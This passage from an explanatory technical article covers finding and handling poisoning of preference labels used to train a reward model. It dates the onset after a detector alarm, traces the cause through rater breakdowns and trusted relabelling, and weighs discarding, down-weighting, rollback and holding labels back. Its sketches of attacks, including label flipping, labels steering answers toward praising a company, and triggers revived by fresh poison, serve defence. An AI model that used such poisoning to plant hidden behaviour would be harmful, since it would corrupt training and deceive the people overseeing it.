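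2. The running total of evidence, without restarts, never falls by $c$ or more from its level just before $t$. Otherwise, the labels after $t$ look too honest.

The limit allows for the stopping rule:

$$c = \ln \frac{2}{\alpha\, u_t}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, such as 0.1, and $u_t$ is the probability that an honest stream would have reached label $t$ without an alarm. The company can estimate $u_t$ by running the detector on simulated honest labels. At label 50,000 of the worked stream, $u_t$ is 0.61 and $c$ is 3.5. By label 300,000, $u_t$ has fallen to 0.05 and $c$ has risen to 6.0. This value of $c$ exceeds the detector's threshold of 4.59 for the fall to 68%, so the first condition no longer rules out any date before the alarm.

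A second version finds the limits by simulating attacks as well. In three simulated cases with different shifts, its 90% sets contained an average of between 4.3 and 4.9 times $1/D$ dates. At that ratio, a set would cover about 800 labels for the fall to 65% and 5,000, or half a day, for the fall to 68%. This version also allows for dependence between labels, such as runs from the same rater, if the company can simulate it. An older method designed for CUSUM was meant to cover the onset in 90% of true alarms but covered it in only 77% to 84%.

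A company that doesn't know the distribution of its data before or after the change can use the method in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026). For each candidate date, the method ranks the observations since then by how unusual they look within that group. If the change had already happened by that date, the ranks should be random. A trend suggests that some observations from before the change are mixed in.

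The earliest date in the set is the most useful for cleaning data, because the company can keep everything before it at a stated risk. In a test on wine data where the first 399 samples were white and the rest were red, the method certified the first 386 as white with 90% confidence, so it gave up only 13 good samples. A change from white to red wine is far larger than a two-point fall in agreement. The guarantee also assumes that the order of observations within each period carries no information, which isn't true of labels that come in runs from one rater.

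### What offline analysis adds

Once the labels have been collected, an analyst can ask what changed as well as when. Li and colleagues (2022) divide a record of pairwise comparisons into periods and fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each. Their method tries every possible division and adds a penalty for each extra period to avoid treating noise as a change. It then searches again around each date it found.

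In simulations with 10 to 100 items, the average error was 9 to 13 comparisons. But the simulated changes reversed the whole ranking, reversed each half of it, or swapped the two halves. The first simulation took 50 seconds for 2,000 comparisons. The number of periods to test grows with the square of the number of comparisons, so 100,000 comparisons would take at least 35 hours unless the analyst considered fewer possible onset dates, such as every hundredth comparison.

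The method suits a leaderboard, where the same models meet again and again. In human-feedback data, most answers appear in only one or a few pairs, so there is too little information to give each answer its own score. Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, add measured features to the model. The score of item $i$ becomes

$$\theta_i = a_i + z_i^\top \beta$$

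where $z_i$ lists the item's features, $\beta$ gives their weights, and $a_i$ is whatever the features don't explain. For preference labels, the features could include an answer's length and whether it praises a certain company. A jump in one weight would then suggest what the attacker wants. The company would probably have to drop the separate $a_i$ for each answer, a version that Han and Lee didn't test.

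Their method found the right number of changes in 96% to 100% of simulations, compared with 60% to 95% for the 2022 method, though in half the settings only their method had access to the features. On the same basketball results, the 2022 method found seven changes and theirs found nine. The number of changes found depends partly on the model and the penalty, so an extra change point in old labels isn't proof of an earlier attack.

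### Finding the cause

The easiest first check is to compare the possible onset dates with the company's records of software releases, interface changes, new instructions and staff changes. A match suggests a cause but doesn't prove it. On a site that changes its voting page every eight or nine days, as Chatbot Arena did, a half-day range of possible dates would include a change by chance about 6% of the time. An attacker could also deliberately start on a release day. If possible, the company should undo the change for some raters and see whether their agreement recovers.

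Next, it breaks down the fall by rater, subject and account age. Suppose five of the 100 raters in the worked stream have reversed every label, which lowers the pooled rate to 68%. By the time of a typical alarm, each rater has supplied about 38 labels since the onset. The five would match the reward model on about 11 of those labels instead of 27, while the others would stay near 70%. If an attacker had instead flipped 5% of everyone's labels, each rater would lose less than one match on average, and no individual would stand out. A fall of similar size in every group could also come from a software fault or an honest change of opinion.

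If the cause is still unclear, trusted raters can judge a random sample of pairs from before and after the estimated onset, in mixed order and without seeing the dates or original labels. If honest opinion has changed, the trusted raters will also choose the reward model's favourite less often on the later pairs. If the labels are poisoned, their rate should stay the same. To compare a rate $p_0$ with a rate $p_1$, each period needs about

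$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\bigr]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

pairs. The two constants allow a 5% chance of reporting a fall that isn't there and a 10% chance of missing a real one.

Comparing the original and trusted labels on the same later pairs takes fewer judgments. If the labels are poisoned, the original raters will have chosen the favourite less often than the trusted raters. The second row assumes that honest people agree on 75% of pairs and that the two groups normally choose the favourite equally often.

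| Test | To tell 70% from 68% | To tell 70% from 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted raters' choices, before and after | 9,200 pairs from each period | 1,500 pairs from each period |
| Original and trusted labels on the same later pairs | 5,600 pairs | 900 pairs |

If possible, the later pairs should come from after the alarm. The labels just before it contain unusually many mismatches, because mismatches set off the alarm, so using them would make even a false alarm look partly real. At 10,000 labels a day, 5,600 new pairs take more than 13 hours to arrive. If each judgment takes two minutes, the trusted raters then need about 190 hours of work.

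Checking one suspected rater takes much less relabelling. If honest people agree on 75% of pairs, nine relabelled pairs are enough to distinguish an honest rater from one who reverses every label, with about a 5% chance of either mistake. With 25 pairs, the chance of wrongly accusing an honest rater drops to about 0.3%.

### What to do with the labels and the model

The table compares five responses to an attack that flips 5% of labels at random. On average, 3,830 labels arrive between the onset and the alarm, and 191 of them are poisoned. The first response includes an extra 3,500 labels in case the estimated onset is too late.

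| Response | Effect on the poison | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discard everything since the onset | Removes nearly all of it from the dataset | About 7,300 labels, 97% of them honest |
| Discard only suspect sources | Works if the poison comes from a few raters | Few labels, but some raters may be innocent |
| Give the labels a weight of 0.2 | Reduces 191 poisoned labels to the equivalent of 38 | 80% of the honest labels' weight |
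| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Removes its effect on the model | Up to about four releases' worth of training |
| Hold new labels for a day | Usually keeps it from reaching training at all | Every model trains on labels at least a day old |

Even if the company discarded all the suspect labels after every false alarm, it would lose only about 7% of its labels. It can also set the labels aside and restore them if the investigation finds nothing wrong. The safety margin is worth keeping because dating the onset 1,500 labels too late would leave about 75 poisoned labels in the training set.

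Removing only the suspect sources keeps more data, but it can distort what remains. If the company drops all new accounts, it also loses the opinions of honest newcomers. Down-weighting is a reasonable compromise while the cause is uncertain. It is less suitable for a trigger attack, where there may be no honest labels to counteract the poisoned ones that remain.

These measures don't repair a model that has already trained on the poison. The average delay is about nine hours, so a five-hour training loop would ship at least one contaminated model before the alarm, and usually two. The company has to return to a checkpoint from before the earliest plausible onset and retrain on the cleaned labels. Further training on clean labels isn't a safe substitute, because Sanderson and colleagues found that a little fresh poison could revive a trigger that clean training had suppressed.

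For a loop this fast, holding labels back is the best standing precaution. A one-day hold is longer than the detection delay in all but 1–2% of attacks of this strength. Against a fall to 65%, six hours would usually be enough. The main drawback is that the labels describe answers from a model about five versions old, so they may miss the newest model's mistakes. Weak attacks can still get through. If an attacker flips only 0.5% of labels and chooses only matches, detection takes about 22,300 labels on average, and roughly 60 poisoned labels leave the one-day hold before the alarm.

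### Restarting the detector

The company should restart the detector at once, with its sum reset to zero and its baseline unchanged. The restart also tests whether the first alarm was real. If that alarm was false, the chance of another within 5,000 labels, or half a day, is about 5%. If the agreement rate is still 68%, the chance is about 75%. A second alarm in that period raises the odds of a real change about fifteenfold. If only one in twenty first alarms is real, the second raises the probability of a real change from 5% to about 45%.

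Any new baseline estimate should use only labels from before the earliest plausible onset. Using the latest labels is dangerous because an attack still under way would become part of the baseline. Restarting with the baseline-free detector from Saha and Ramdas would have the same problem.

If the company has suspended some raters, it needs to recalculate the baseline from the old labels of those who remain. Suppose new accounts supplied 10% of labels and matched the reward model 65% of the time. Without them, the honest rate is 70.6% instead of 70%, and a detector still set to 70% will take longer to flag the next attack.

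If the investigation shows that honest people have changed their minds, the old baseline is no longer useful. Once trusted raters have checked a sample of the labels collected after the latest plausible date of the change, the company can build a new baseline from those labels. A precise baseline takes about ten days of labels. Until it is ready, the company can monitor accuracy on known-answer questions, which shouldn't change with people's tastes, and hold new labels for longer before training on them.
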